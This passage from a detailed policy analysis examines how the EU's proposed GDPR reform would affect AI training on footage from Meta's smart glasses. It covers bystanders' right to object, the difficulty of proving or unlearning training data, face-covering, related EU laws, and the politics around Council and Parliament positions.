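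An unconditional right to object would not directly help a bystander who doesn't know she was filmed. If Meta holds pictures of 1,000 bystanders, ten of them find out, and three of those ten have strong personal grounds for objecting, Article 21 protects three people and an unconditional right protects up to ten. The other 990 are in the same position under both. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar whenever few people learn of the recording.

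Sardeli told Soares that the Council's text would reduce people's control over their data and let companies train "without obstacles". She also said that bystanders cannot effectively opt out of a recording they know nothing about. If she is right about that, bystanders have the least to lose from the Council's change. The change would mainly affect people who know that a company has their data, such as someone with 15 years of Facebook posts or a long history of chats with an AI assistant. "Without obstacles" is an overstatement, because Article 21 and the weighing of interests would remain.

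Still, an unconditional right could help bystanders indirectly. Organisations such as noyb could publish one standard letter for everybody, which doesn't work well under Article 21 because each person needs their own grounds. If thousands of people objected and Meta could not refuse any of them, it might find it cheaper to remove all bystanders than to search for each objector. That is speculative, since Meta could also answer most letters by saying that it cannot identify the sender in any picture.

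People might also object in advance by telling Meta never to train on any picture of them, so they wouldn't need to know about a particular recording. But Meta would have to recognise them whenever they appeared, so it would need to keep a list of their faces even though they don't want it to process their faces. A signal from the person's phone could avoid this, much like the phone alerts that the EDPB suggested. But it would protect only people who had signed up and had their phones with them, and the glasses would have to work out which face in view was the phone owner's.

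Toluwa would benefit more clearly from an unconditional right. She knows about the video and can give Meta the link, and she would not have to explain to the company why a stranger's secret recording bothers her, which she may not want to do. The right would matter most for footage that people can find, especially clips that wearers post publicly.

### Proving that a picture trained a model

A company that receives an objection may answer that it never used the picture. Outsiders can look for evidence in several ways, but these methods are poorly suited to a bystander.

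The most convincing evidence would be to make the model reproduce the picture. But models are most likely to memorise material that appears many times in their training data, such as a famous photograph. A picture of the woman that appears once would probably leave no copy that anyone could extract. If a model that only produces text describes a woman in a red coat in a café, it could have learned to do so from other pictures.

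Another method, *membership inference*, relies on the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on than on new ones. A tester measures the model's error on the picture and checks whether it is unusually small. But an easy picture, such as a plain photograph of a cake, may also produce a small error in a model that wasn't trained on it. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would ideally compare the model with one trained on the same data without the picture, but only the company could build that second model.

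Even a fairly good test can mislead when few of the pictures tested were in the training data. Suppose a test detects 10% of the pictures a company used and wrongly flags 1% of those it did not. If people test 100,000 pictures and the company used 100 of them, the test will flag about 10 of the used pictures and 999 of the others. A flagged picture would then have only about a 1% chance of having been used, and a judge would need much stronger evidence than that.

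The woman in the café does not have the picture, so she has nothing to test. She would also need the model's internal error values, which an ordinary user of an AI assistant does not see.

People who expect their material to be copied can plant unusual, random-looking details in it and later check whether the model has memorised them. A photographer could do this with an online portfolio, but a passer-by can hardly do it with her face. Someone could still stage a test by carrying a sign showing a random code past a cooperating wearer. If a model later completed the code, that would be good evidence that the company had used the footage. If it didn't, that would prove little, because the model might have trained on the sign without memorising it.

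The best evidence is probably in the company's records, which should show which pictures went into a dataset and which dataset trained which model. Data protection authorities can demand such records and inspect a company's premises under Article 58 of the GDPR. The law also requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, so the woman should not have to solve the technical problem herself in a complaint. She would still need to persuade an authority to investigate her case, and the records would have to be good enough to trace a single picture. Proving her case may be harder in court, as the Illinois case over facial data suggests.

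### Removing a picture's influence

If Meta accepts a filmed person's objection before training, it can delete the file and keep the footage out of training. After training, the right to object becomes "largely theoretical", according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

This is because each training example slightly changes many of the model's numbers, and later examples change the same numbers again. No number corresponds to the woman's footage alone, so there is no separate record of her in the model to delete.

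The only sure way to remove a filmed person's image from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This is extremely expensive for a large model, and another objection a week later could require doing it again. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts and training a separate, smaller model on each, so that they need to retrain only the one that used the image. But several small models each trained on a fraction of the data usually perform worse than one trained on all of it, which makes the method unattractive for a general assistant.

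Researchers are also working on *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. One method reverses the training step, raising the model's error on the unwanted example instead of lowering it. This can make the model worse at handling similar images, because what it learned from the woman's picture overlaps with what it learned from other pictures of cafés. The information may also remain in the model in a form that further training brings back. Checking whether the unlearning worked raises the same difficulty as proving that the picture was in the training data, because the ideal comparison is again a model trained without it.

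Companies can more easily filter what a model produces, for example by blocking descriptions or images of a named person. Such a filter would protect a woman whose name and history the model had learned, but it would do very little for an unnamed woman in a café, because nobody can ask the model about her.

The trace in the model is probably the smallest part of the harm to her. The stored picture matters more because contractors can look at it, someone could steal it, and Meta could use it again to train the next model. A late objection can still address all three risks, and Meta promised in Cologne to respect late objections in future training. It is therefore fair to call the right "largely theoretical" for the existing model, but too pessimistic to say the same about the stored picture.

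According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, authorities could go further and order a company to erase unlawfully processed training data and, in some cases, the model itself. An authority seems very unlikely to do this over one picture, but it might if it found that Meta had unlawfully trained on footage of bystanders in general.

### Covering faces before training

Removing people from the pictures before training protects them even if they never learn of the recording. Software looks for faces in a picture, then blurs them, covers them or replaces them with artificial ones. Covering is the safest, because a light blur leaves some of the original information, which other software may be able to match to a known face. The grey ovals that Meta described in Amsterdam would remove a face completely if the software found it.

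The difficult part is finding the person's face. Detection software is more likely to miss faces that are small, turned away, partly hidden or badly lit, as many are in the background of a café. Video is harder to protect than a single picture because one clear frame is enough to identify someone. If software finds a person's face in 99% of frames, it will probably protect them in a single picture. But a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and if the errors were independent, the chance of covering the face in every one would be only about 5%. The real result should be better, because software can follow a face from one frame to the next and fill in the gaps.

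It also matters when Meta covers the faces. If the glasses cover them before sending a picture, neither Meta's servers nor its contractors receive the face. If Meta covers them only when preparing the training data, the original may stay on its servers and employees may see it. Covering her face at that later stage would still keep it out of the model, but would not have prevented much of what the workers in Kenya described.

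A friend might recognise the woman even if her face were covered, and sound recordings would need separate treatment. Meta could go further and discard every picture that contains a bystander, or remove everything except the object the wearer asked about. That would barely affect training for questions like the one about the cake. It would do more harm to the training of an assistant that has to warn a blind wearer about an approaching cyclist, because the model has to learn about the people in the scene.

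Some wearers also need the assistant to see people. Karina Henseleit, a disability adviser who has been blind from birth, uses smart glasses to describe her reflection, including stains on her clothes, according to *Wer erkannt wird*. If the device covered every face, she could lose part of that description. But Meta could analyse the full picture to answer her, then delete it and keep only a copy with the faces covered for training. Blind wearers' needs are therefore a much stronger reason to let the assistant see faces than to train AI on strangers' faces.

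## Which kinds of glasses footage would the reform make easier to use?

The reform would mainly help Meta with pictures that wearers send to the AI assistant, especially pictures that happen to show something sensitive, such as a patient in a clinic. It would change nothing for a video that stays on the wearer's phone, because Meta has no copy to train on. It would mostly confirm what Meta already does with videos on public Instagram accounts. Soares was right that the changes could make glasses footage easier to use, but only for some kinds.

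Suppose the man with the glasses makes five recordings. He films a busy street and keeps the video on his phone. He asks the assistant to translate a road sign while a stranger stands under it. He posts a video of a street musician and her audience to his public Instagram account. He asks the assistant to read out a notice in a clinic's waiting room, with several patients in the picture. He asks it what a warning sign at a swimming pool means, with other people's children in the picture.

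The clinic and pool pictures reach Meta only because he asked the assistant about them. If he had filmed the same scenes for his own album, they would be in the same position as the street video.

In the table, "settled" means the wording of the law or a CJEU judgment answers the question, and "inference" means a prediction of what a regulator or court would decide. The last two columns are all inference because neither text is law.

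| Footage | Does Meta hold it? | Possible legal basis for training | Present law | Commission's proposal | Council's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street video kept on the phone | No, according to Meta | None needed without a copy | Meta needs the wearer's consent to copy it from the phone (settled) | No real change | No real change |
| Road sign and stranger, sent to the assistant | Yes, at least briefly | Legitimate interest | Hard to justify unless Meta hides the stranger (inference) | Somewhat easier, but the stranger can object without giving reasons | Somewhat easier, and an objection needs personal grounds |
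| Public Instagram video | Yes | Legitimate interest | Probably lawful for ordinary posts (inference from one German ruling) | Confirms the practice, but people in the video can object without giving reasons | Confirms the practice |
| Clinic waiting room, sent to the assistant | Yes, at least briefly | Legitimate interest plus an Article 9 exception | Health data needs an exception (settled), and Meta probably has none (inference) | Meta may keep what it could not reasonably avoid or remove | Similar, with a stricter duty to delete and possibly no exception for pictures sent with a question |
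| Children at a pool, sent to the assistant | Yes, at least briefly | Legitimate interest | Children's interests carry extra weight (settled), so training is very hard to justify (inference) | Still very hard, and parents can object without giving reasons | Still very hard |

### The street video and the Instagram video

The new article on AI would matter for the street video only if Meta began copying videos from phones. Meta would then need the man's consent to copy the video and a separate legal basis for using the images of everyone in it. The reform would make only that legal basis easier to establish.

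Meta already has a copy of the Instagram video and relies on legitimate interest. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that two lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, think the Commission's Article 88c essentially confirms existing law. That seems right for ordinary public posts, since the Cologne court let Meta train on them without such an article.

The reform would make more difference if someone in the musician's audience were wearing a political party's badge. Under the Cologne court's reasoning, the ban on using sensitive data applies only after that person asks Meta to remove the information. Under the Commission's text, Meta would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove what it found, even if nobody had asked it to. The new exception is looser than a literal reading of Article 9 but in this respect stricter than the Cologne court's reading.

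The Commission's text would also let people in the audience object for themselves, without giving reasons, whereas Meta's existing process leaves objections to the account holder. Under the Council's text, audience members would still need personal grounds to object.

### The stranger under the road sign

Meta's contract with the man may justify processing his own data to translate the sign. Meta cannot rely on that contract for the stranger, who is not a party to it. The stranger has not consented, so legitimate interest is the only realistic basis for analysing the picture and for training on it.

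Analysing the picture for the translation is much easier to justify than using it for training. The man asked for the translation, it takes a few seconds, and Meta could delete the picture afterwards. A regulator may well accept the translation but reject the training, even though the new article would cover both.

Whether the reform changes the result probably depends on what Meta does with the picture before training on it. If the glasses reliably cover the stranger's face and Meta crops the picture to the sign, Meta has a fairly good case even under current law. If contractors can see a recognisable person, Meta should lose under all three texts, unless the courts treat the new article as a presumption in favour of AI companies. The reform is most likely to change the result in cases between these two, for example if the software usually covers faces but misses some.

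noyb warns that the Council's article would reach people who have never been customers of an AI company. The stranger is one of them. But legitimate interest already allows companies to process the data of non-customers in some circumstances, so the article would not bring them within reach for the first time. What it might do is weaken their best argument, which is that they have no relationship with Meta and could not have expected it to use their image.

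### The clinic waiting room

The legal answer changes most for the clinic picture. Being in a cancer clinic's waiting room suggests something about a person's health, so Meta would normally need the patients' explicit consent, but it does not know who they are. The Cologne court's way around the consent requirement is even less certain here than it was for public posts.

Under the Commission's exception for leftover sensitive data, Meta would not necessarily break the law if the waiting-room picture ended up in its training data despite proper precautions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that AI needs no such privilege because the existing GDPR rules are sufficient. Under those rules, Meta generally could not use the picture.

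A note by the Council of the EU confirms that the exception should apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data. One picture of a waiting room among millions of pictures of street signs and restaurant menus would meet that condition. But if Meta gathered thousands of pictures from hospitals to teach the assistant to guide visitors around them, it would struggle to argue that it had collected patients' health data by accident.

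Meta would also have to show that its precautions were adequate. If wearers have switched on location services, Meta could discard pictures taken at hospitals and clinics before anyone looked at them. That is fairly cheap, so a regulator might ask why a company had not done it. For other pictures, Meta would need software that recognises medical settings, and that software would sometimes fail. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) warn in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, that allowing leftover sensitive data in training sets gives companies more discretion. They conclude that this would make clear safeguards, audits and well-resourced supervisors more important.

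A small change in the Council's text could remove the exception for this picture. In May 2026, the Council's Cypriot presidency proposed that the exception should not cover data collected through "prompts", according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. A prompt is what a user gives an AI system to respond to. A picture sent with a spoken question fits that description well, although Meta might argue that only the question is the prompt. A company that could not erase such data would have to protect it "against any further processing or any processing for other purposes".

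With that exclusion, the reform would do little to make the clinic picture easier to use, but the exception could still cover an Instagram video of the same waiting room. Cornelißen's summary of the October mandate does not mention the exclusion, so the member states may have dropped it. The exclusion could matter more for smart glasses than the better-known dispute over legitimate interest.

### Children at the pool

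Article 9 does not list childhood or nudity, so a picture of a child in swimwear is not automatically special category data. It would be if, for example, the picture showed an insulin pump on the child's arm. Otherwise the child's protection comes mainly from the weighing of interests, in which Meta would have to explain why improving its assistant justifies using pictures of other people's children at a pool. It is hard to think of a convincing explanation, because Meta can train an assistant to read warning signs without those pictures.

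The Commission's sentence about children adds nothing to Article 6(1)(f), so its absence from the Council's text should not change the result. However, ETUCE points out that member states interpret the GDPR differently. It was concerned with schools, but interpretations could also differ for footage from pools. One authority might reject any training on footage of recognisable children, while another might accept it if Meta blurred their faces.

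Neither text would require Meta to identify which people in a picture are children. Software that estimates age would make mistakes, particularly with teenagers, and would itself have to analyse the children's appearance. Meta could avoid estimating ages by removing everyone from the picture or excluding footage of pools from its training data.

### Reading data from the glasses or phone

Even if the GDPR stated that AI training can be a legitimate interest, other laws would still limit what Meta can do. The most important one for the street video is the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on privacy in electronic communications. Under Article 5(3), a company generally needs the user's consent to read information stored on a device. It does not need consent if access is necessary only to transmit a communication, or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

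A company cannot avoid this rule by invoking the GDPR. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that companies cannot rely on the GDPR's legal bases for processing that the ePrivacy rules govern. Meta therefore could not use a legitimate interest in AI training to search people's photo albums without asking them. This is settled, and the Council's new article on AI would not change it.

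The rule is harder to apply to the road sign. The man asked for a translation, so the glasses may send the picture without separate consent. Training is not necessary for the translation, so there is a good argument that Meta needs his consent if it also collects the picture for training. Meta could answer that the picture has already left the device for a permitted reason and that only the GDPR governs its later use. If Meta does need consent, a setting that is on by default would not be enough.

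The Commission wanted to move the main rules on access to devices into the GDPR, as Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė describe. The Council would leave them in the ePrivacy Directive and add exceptions for purposes such as a website's own visitor statistics, technical security and measuring some kinds of advertising. Cornelißen lists all the exceptions, and AI training is not among them. One exception covers a requested service "including its functions", and Meta might try to stretch that wording to cover improvements to the assistant. Member states would have 24 months after the law took effect to put the changes into national law.

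This rule protects the wearer as the user of the device. The stranger under the sign cannot refuse access to someone else's glasses.

### Face databases and combined data

The AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". A company would break this rule if it collected faces indiscriminately from public Instagram videos so that its software could identify people, whether the videos were filmed with glasses or phones. Training an assistant to describe a street does not normally create such a database.

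The ban might not apply if Meta built a face database from pictures that wearers send to its assistant, because those pictures are not scraped from the internet and a camera on someone's face is not CCTV in the ordinary sense. This is an inference from the ban's wording, and Article 9 of the GDPR would still be a serious obstacle.

Meta is one of the large platforms, known as gatekeepers, that the Digital Markets Act covers. Under Article 5(2), Meta needs a user's consent to combine personal data from a designated service such as Instagram with data from its other services, or to use personal data from Instagram in a service that it provides separately. Meta cannot rely on legitimate interest instead, so a new GDPR article confirming legitimate interest would not remove the consent requirement.

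Meta would clearly need the man's consent to link his assistant pictures to his Instagram profile to learn about his tastes. Whether it would need consent for general AI training is less certain. The Cologne court did not treat Meta's mixed training set as combining data in this sense. But using Instagram videos to improve a separate AI assistant looks quite like the second situation in Article 5(2), and the CJEU may eventually have to decide whether that situation covers it.

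The Commission's proposed Article 88c would not override EU laws that explicitly require consent, which should include the Digital Markets Act. This would help the man wearing the glasses more than the people he films, because Article 5(2) of that Act protects users of Meta's services. A stranger without a Meta account could not rely on it, and one with an account would still have to show that the picture counts as data from their use of those services.

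### Secret filming and the right to one's image

National laws add limits, mostly on the person who records or publishes. German image-rights law generally requires people's consent before someone distributes or publicly displays a picture of them, with exceptions for cases such as people who appear only incidentally in a wider scene. The musician could therefore have a claim against the man for posting a close-up of her, but someone crossing the square in the background probably would not. Training an AI model on the picture does not obviously distribute or display it, so this law would seldom stop Meta from doing so.

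German criminal law bans certain unauthorised pictures taken in homes and in rooms specially shielded from view. A changing cubicle or a doctor's consulting room is much more likely to count as a shielded room than a shared waiting room or an open pool. The law also bans the unauthorised recording of private speech, which can matter more with glasses. Recording two patients' quiet conversation in a waiting room could be a crime even if a silent picture of the room might not be.

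French criminal law prohibits recording someone's image in a private place without consent if this violates their privacy. It also punishes people who knowingly keep or use such a recording. In principle, this could apply to a company that trained AI on a clip after learning that the wearer had recorded it illegally. A company that did not know would be very hard to prosecute, and a company can easily remain unaware when its training data is anonymous.

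These laws can still affect Meta indirectly. Wünschelbaum argues that other legal standards help determine whether an interest is legitimate under the GDPR and what people can reasonably expect. If national law prohibits filming in a changing room, people there can expect that nobody will use pictures of them to train AI. Neither version of the reform would change that expectation, but Meta would need some way to recognise such pictures in order to exclude them.

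### Is the law or Meta's own policy the tighter limit?

Meta's policy currently limits the use of the street video more than the law would. The law would allow Meta to ask wearers for access to their albums and then argue that it had a legitimate interest in using the images of the people in them. Meta says it does not train on these videos. But it can change its policy much faster than the EU can change a law, and it changed its policy on American voice recordings in 2025.

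For public Instagram videos, the two limits are close together because the Cologne court relied on Meta's own safeguards when it allowed the training. Even if the GDPR mentioned AI, Meta could not safely drop those safeguards, because they would still count in the weighing of interests.

The law appears to be the tighter limit for pictures sent to the assistant, especially those from the clinic and the pool. Meta's British terms allow it to use such pictures to improve its AI, although British law is still close to the GDPR and the EDPB considers this use very difficult to justify. If Meta does not train on pictures from European wearers, its practice in the EU is stricter than the law. However, reports of its lawyer's denial in Amsterdam conflict, so they are not a clear promise. The reform would relax the legal limit for these pictures in particular.

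## Who supports the change, who opposes it, and why?

The Commission, most EU governments and the technology industry support a GDPR article on AI training, mainly so that companies know in advance that they may rely on legitimate interest. Privacy organisations, consumer groups and trade unions oppose it. They say people would lose control of their data, and they expect large American companies to gain the most. Germany pushed hard for the article but voted against the Council's overall position on 21 October 2026, apparently for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Parliament is deeply divided and expects to settle its position in February 2027.

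### Would companies gain legal certainty?

A company that relies on legitimate interest today must judge for itself whether it passes the test, and may learn only after training its AI that a regulator disagrees. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, told the Commission that the EDPB had not solved this problem. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can justify AI training, but ICLE thinks its opinion leaves regulators so much discretion that companies cannot rely on it when they plan. In its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), the German industry association Bitkom described Article 88c as an important step towards a clear legal basis.

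Meta's experience gives this complaint some support. Meta postponed its European training by almost a year after the Irish regulator raised concerns. After the Irish regulator allowed the training, the Hamburg commissioner prepared to block it, although both authorities were applying the same GDPR. A company with fewer lawyers might have given up, and that risk is the best argument for a clearer rule across the EU.

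It is unclear whether the new article would give companies more legal certainty about training AI. If it leaves the weighing of interests as it is, Meta would know little more than it does now about whether it may train on a picture of a woman in a café. If it does give Meta that certainty, it must do so by giving her interests less weight against Meta's, which is what opponents fear. Supporters cannot easily promise companies much more certainty while also promising the public that nothing important will change.

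Some supporters of Article 88c had a more protective version in mind than the one the Council adopted. ICLE endorsed the article "subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object", and the law firm Noerr also mentioned a right to object when it welcomed the proposal. The Council's version still permits the use of personal data to train AI, but it doesn't include the unconditional right to object.

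Several governments disliked having any AI article. Ströbele Romero reported that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is technologically neutral, meaning it sets the same rules whatever technology a company uses. If legislators write a special rule for AI, other industries may ask for their own. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real people's data, and to anonymise it. Spain's demand would help bystanders the most, because Meta would have to explain why it needed recognisable people in its training pictures.

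### Who would benefit economically?

Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, said the Council's changes would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation, according to White. Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament who helps lead its work on the reform, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

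The Commission's published savings have little bearing on this argument. Marchandon, reporting for Reuters when the Commission presented the package, listed at least €225 million a year from less AI paperwork for smaller companies, a one-time saving of about €1.5 billion from exemptions to cloud rules, and up to €150 billion a year from a digital "business wallet". None of these savings comes from letting companies train AI on personal data.

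noyb expects the article to have the opposite effect. Most European companies have neither as much data nor as much money as their American competitors, so permission to use existing data is worth more to Google or Meta than to a start-up. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called the Council's decision the biggest gift that member states had ever made to US technology companies. noyb also warned that data from European companies could end up with American or Chinese providers whose platforms they use.

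ICLE answered a similar objection from noyb about the definition of personal data by pointing out that research institutions and small companies could also benefit from a narrower definition. They could benefit from the AI article too, since it would apply to every developer. A small company might even value legal certainty more than Meta does, because it cannot afford years of litigation. But the article would help a company that has billions of posts more than one that has to buy its data.

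For smart glasses, noyb has the better argument. Meta dominates the market, so most pictures that wearers send to an assistant go to Meta. A European competitor would have the same legal right to train on its customers' pictures but far fewer customers. Meta could use Europeans' pictures to improve its assistant, which would make it harder for competitors to catch up. Europe would still benefit, because wearers would get a better product and EssilorLuxottica is Franco-Italian.

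Salla shares part of noyb's concern. She would prefer European companies to use European data, and suggests including the data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Neither the Commission's Article 88c nor the Council's version requires such payment. Salla headed Meta's EU affairs office before she entered politics. Critics of the reform may hold that against her, although her payment proposal would cost Meta money.

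Robin Berjon, a digital policy expert, questions whether weaker rules help competitiveness at all. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, he argues that people and businesses invest and trade more in markets where they can depend on protection and predictable enforcement. He thinks a few parts of the Commission's proposal achieve real simplification, but that more of them would undermine its aims. His argument about protection applies fairly well to smart glasses, since cafés and employers may ban them if people do not trust what happens to the footage.

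### Would people lose control of their data?

noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" because people shared photos and messages for one reason and companies would now use them for another. Supporters answer that the GDPR's other protections remain. Helen McEntee, Ireland's foreign minister, said the agreement would maintain high standards for privacy and citizens' rights, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Whether those protections would still restrain AI companies depends on how courts read the new article.

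The teachers' union federation ETUCE fears that suppliers of educational software could use schools' records of pupils' special needs, behaviour and wellbeing to train commercial AI. Parents share this information so that schools can teach and look after their children. ETUCE fears that families would stop trusting schools with it if suppliers used it this way.

Existing rules partly address this concern, because a supplier that handles records on a school's instructions is normally a processor and may not use those records for its own purposes. Article 88bis would not by itself change that. The risk is greater when the supplier decides how to use the data, for instance in an app that pupils join directly. ETUCE is also right that the ordinary weighing of interests gives education no special protection.

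The Commission's proposal could also make it harder for people to find out what data a company holds about them, by letting the company refuse to provide a copy if the person "abuses" the right to request it for purposes other than protecting that data. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) gives the example of Uber and Ola drivers who won a court case over access to data about their work. Ola had argued that the drivers' requests were an abuse.

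Trade unions make the same objection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The change would probably not affect the woman in the café if she asked Meta for her picture in order to object to its use, because that is a data protection purpose. An employee whose boss filmed her with smart glasses might be less protected if she wanted the footage for a dispute about her dismissal. The company would have to show reasonable grounds for refusing her request.

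### The missing assessment and the regulators' opinion

The Commission proposed the reform without a full impact assessment. According to noyb, the Commission also did not assess the effects on fundamental rights or directly involve the EU's expert group on data protection. The recitals of the Commission's proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), describe the changes as targeted amendments that would preserve the same level of protection. A shorter procedure would be easier to defend if that were true.

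In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote that the proposal contained "significant changes" that went beyond targeted or technical amendments. ICLE quotes this passage.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor considered the new definition of personal data the most serious problem. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The joint opinion argued that the Commission had taken one element from a single court judgment and left out its context. It recommended deleting the change and letting the EDPB explain in guidance how companies should make data anonymous or pseudonymous.

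The Council's position is close to the advice in the joint opinion, but governments had their own objections by February, so the opinion may have strengthened a decision they were already making.

ICLE sees a conflict of interest when the authorities that enforce the GDPR also shape its scope. It notes that EDPB guidance is formally non-binding but guides enforcement across Europe and is very hard to challenge in court. This concern is reasonable for guidance but weaker for the joint opinion, because EU law requires the Commission to consult the Supervisor on proposals like this one, and Parliament and the Council are free to ignore the opinion.

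ICLE also complains that the joint opinion predicts harm to fundamental rights without any data or model of how enforcement would change. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to the Commission, which wants to change the law. An impact assessment could have examined, for example, how often people who are not a company's customers manage to object to its use of their data. That would have been very useful for judging the effect on people filmed with smart glasses.

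On AI training, both sides can cite the EDPB's 2024 opinion, which accepts that companies can rely on legitimate interest. Supporters argue that legislators should confirm this in law. Opponents can reply that if companies can already rely on legitimate interest, they do not need a new article.

### Did lobbying shape the proposal?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigate corporate lobbying, compared the Commission's proposal with what technology companies and their associations had asked for. The two match closely on AI. The industry association CCIA wanted the EU to reaffirm legitimate interest and provide "harmonised legal certainty for AI training". DigitalEurope, whose members include all the largest technology companies, asked the Commission to reinforce legitimate interest for developing products, including AI models. The two groups call this a top priority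 of the industry's lobbying.

They also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, an increase of about a third. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, so they do not show how much companies spent on the GDPR or Article 88c.

The comparison is good evidence that the industry got much of what it wanted from the Commission, but weaker evidence that the Commission acted because the industry asked. The EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for some AI training in 2024, and the Commission could have built on that position. The Commission's proposal also included an unconditional right to object, which the industry did not request in any of the statements on AI in the comparison.

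The industry recovered most of what it had initially lost in the Council. After governments reduced Article 88c to a recital, DigitalEurope and more than 30 other associations signed a joint appeal. At the end of June, a group of governments led by Germany obtained a delay, which DigitalEurope and the Czech association AAVIT welcomed, and the article returned in September.

noyb points out that Ireland, which wrote the September draft, hosts the European headquarters of most of the large American and Chinese AI companies. This gives Ireland an obvious economic interest, but other countries had wanted the article back before Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments from June, Czechia described its return as essential and said that universities as well as industry saw it as a practical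 measure.

### Why Germany voted against the Council's position

EU ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it and reached agreement on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the final text protected trade secrets more strongly, which Agence Europe had described as one of Germany's red lines. The text also included a request for the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies.

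Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI article "with the support of Germany". The two accounts are compatible because the ambassadors voted on the whole 179-page package, not on each article separately.

Germany's comments show that it supports the AI article. In March it reserved its position on the recitals about AI, but by June it was urging the Council to restore Article 88c without its last clause, arguing that a recital would work only in combination with an article. Those comments refer to an earlier German paper for the exact wording, so they don't show whether Germany also wanted to delete the unconditional right to object.

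Germany voted against, and its known reasons concern cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. It wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the new cookie rules first. It also thought websites should have to wait three months, rather than the proposed four, before asking again for permission to track someone, so on this point it wanted a less strict privacy rule.

Germany also had broader complaints. It had wanted to exempt small companies and low-risk processing from the GDPR since at least March, and in late September it delayed a vote so that it could propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals. Even some of its allies did not support the idea. The proposal's failure may have contributed to Germany's vote, but the reports of the vote do not mention this.

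Estonia is the only one of the three with a reported objection to the AI article, so AI may well have influenced its decision. Austria's reasons are unclear. In June, it had joined Germany and six other countries in asking for more time, but most of that group did not vote against the text in October.

Three countries could not have stopped the agreement, because under the Council's usual voting rules a blocking minority needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These three have about 21%. Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia had also criticised the AI article, but none of them was reported as voting against the package.

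### What happens in the Parliament

In the European Parliament, Salla leads work on the reform for the industry committee (ITRE), and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, leads it for the civil liberties committee (LIBE). They must agree on a text both committees can support, but they disagree about the reform's purpose. Salla has called for a real deregulation agenda and accuses the social democrats of not wanting to change the GDPR at all. Kaljurand says she will accept no compromises on data protection and cannot imagine Europe becoming more competitive by eroding fundamental rights.

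Other members proposed more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft. noyb assessed whether over 1,000 of these, covering the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, would strengthen or weaken privacy. It published the results in its *Ranking* (2026) and on a separate website, GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The score in the table is the number of strengthening amendments minus the number of weakening ones.

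| Political group | Weaken privacy | Strengthen privacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 25 | +17 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 25 | 37 | +12 |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | +12 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Members without a group | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 49 | 24 | −25 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 89 | 25 | −64 |
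| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 248 | 24 | −224 |

noyb is campaigning against the reform and decided the grades itself. Its method also counts a small change to cookie rules as much as a new definition of personal data, and a group that proposes more amendments can get a more extreme score. Even so, about nine in ten of the EPP amendments that noyb graded in one direction or the other would weaken privacy, compared with four in ten for the S&D. Stricter or looser grading would probably not reverse that difference. The scores cover the whole reform, however, and do not show how each group would vote on AI training.

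The EPP is the largest group but has only about a quarter of the seats, so it needs partners. If it works with the S&D and Renew, Kaljurand will have more influence, and the Parliament is more likely to ask for safeguards such as the unconditional right to object. The EPP could instead seek a majority with the groups to its right, as it did in November 2025 on companies' sustainability reporting. The Parliament's position on AI training would then probably be closer to the Council's.

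Negotiations with the Council can start only once the Parliament has a position. The Council announced that the Irish presidency would lead them, but Ireland's term ends on 31 December 2026. If the Parliament keeps to its February timetable, Lithuania will negotiate for the governments instead.

The negotiators could adopt the Council's AI article, return to the Commission's version or write a new one. Any deal would need a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, which means at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. For the AI Act part of the package, negotiators reached a deal about seven weeks after both sides had agreed their positions. At that speed, the GDPR changes could become law in the summer of 2027, but they will probably take longer because the Parliament is more divided and the two sides face no approaching deadline.

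## What are European courts and authorities doing about the glasses now?

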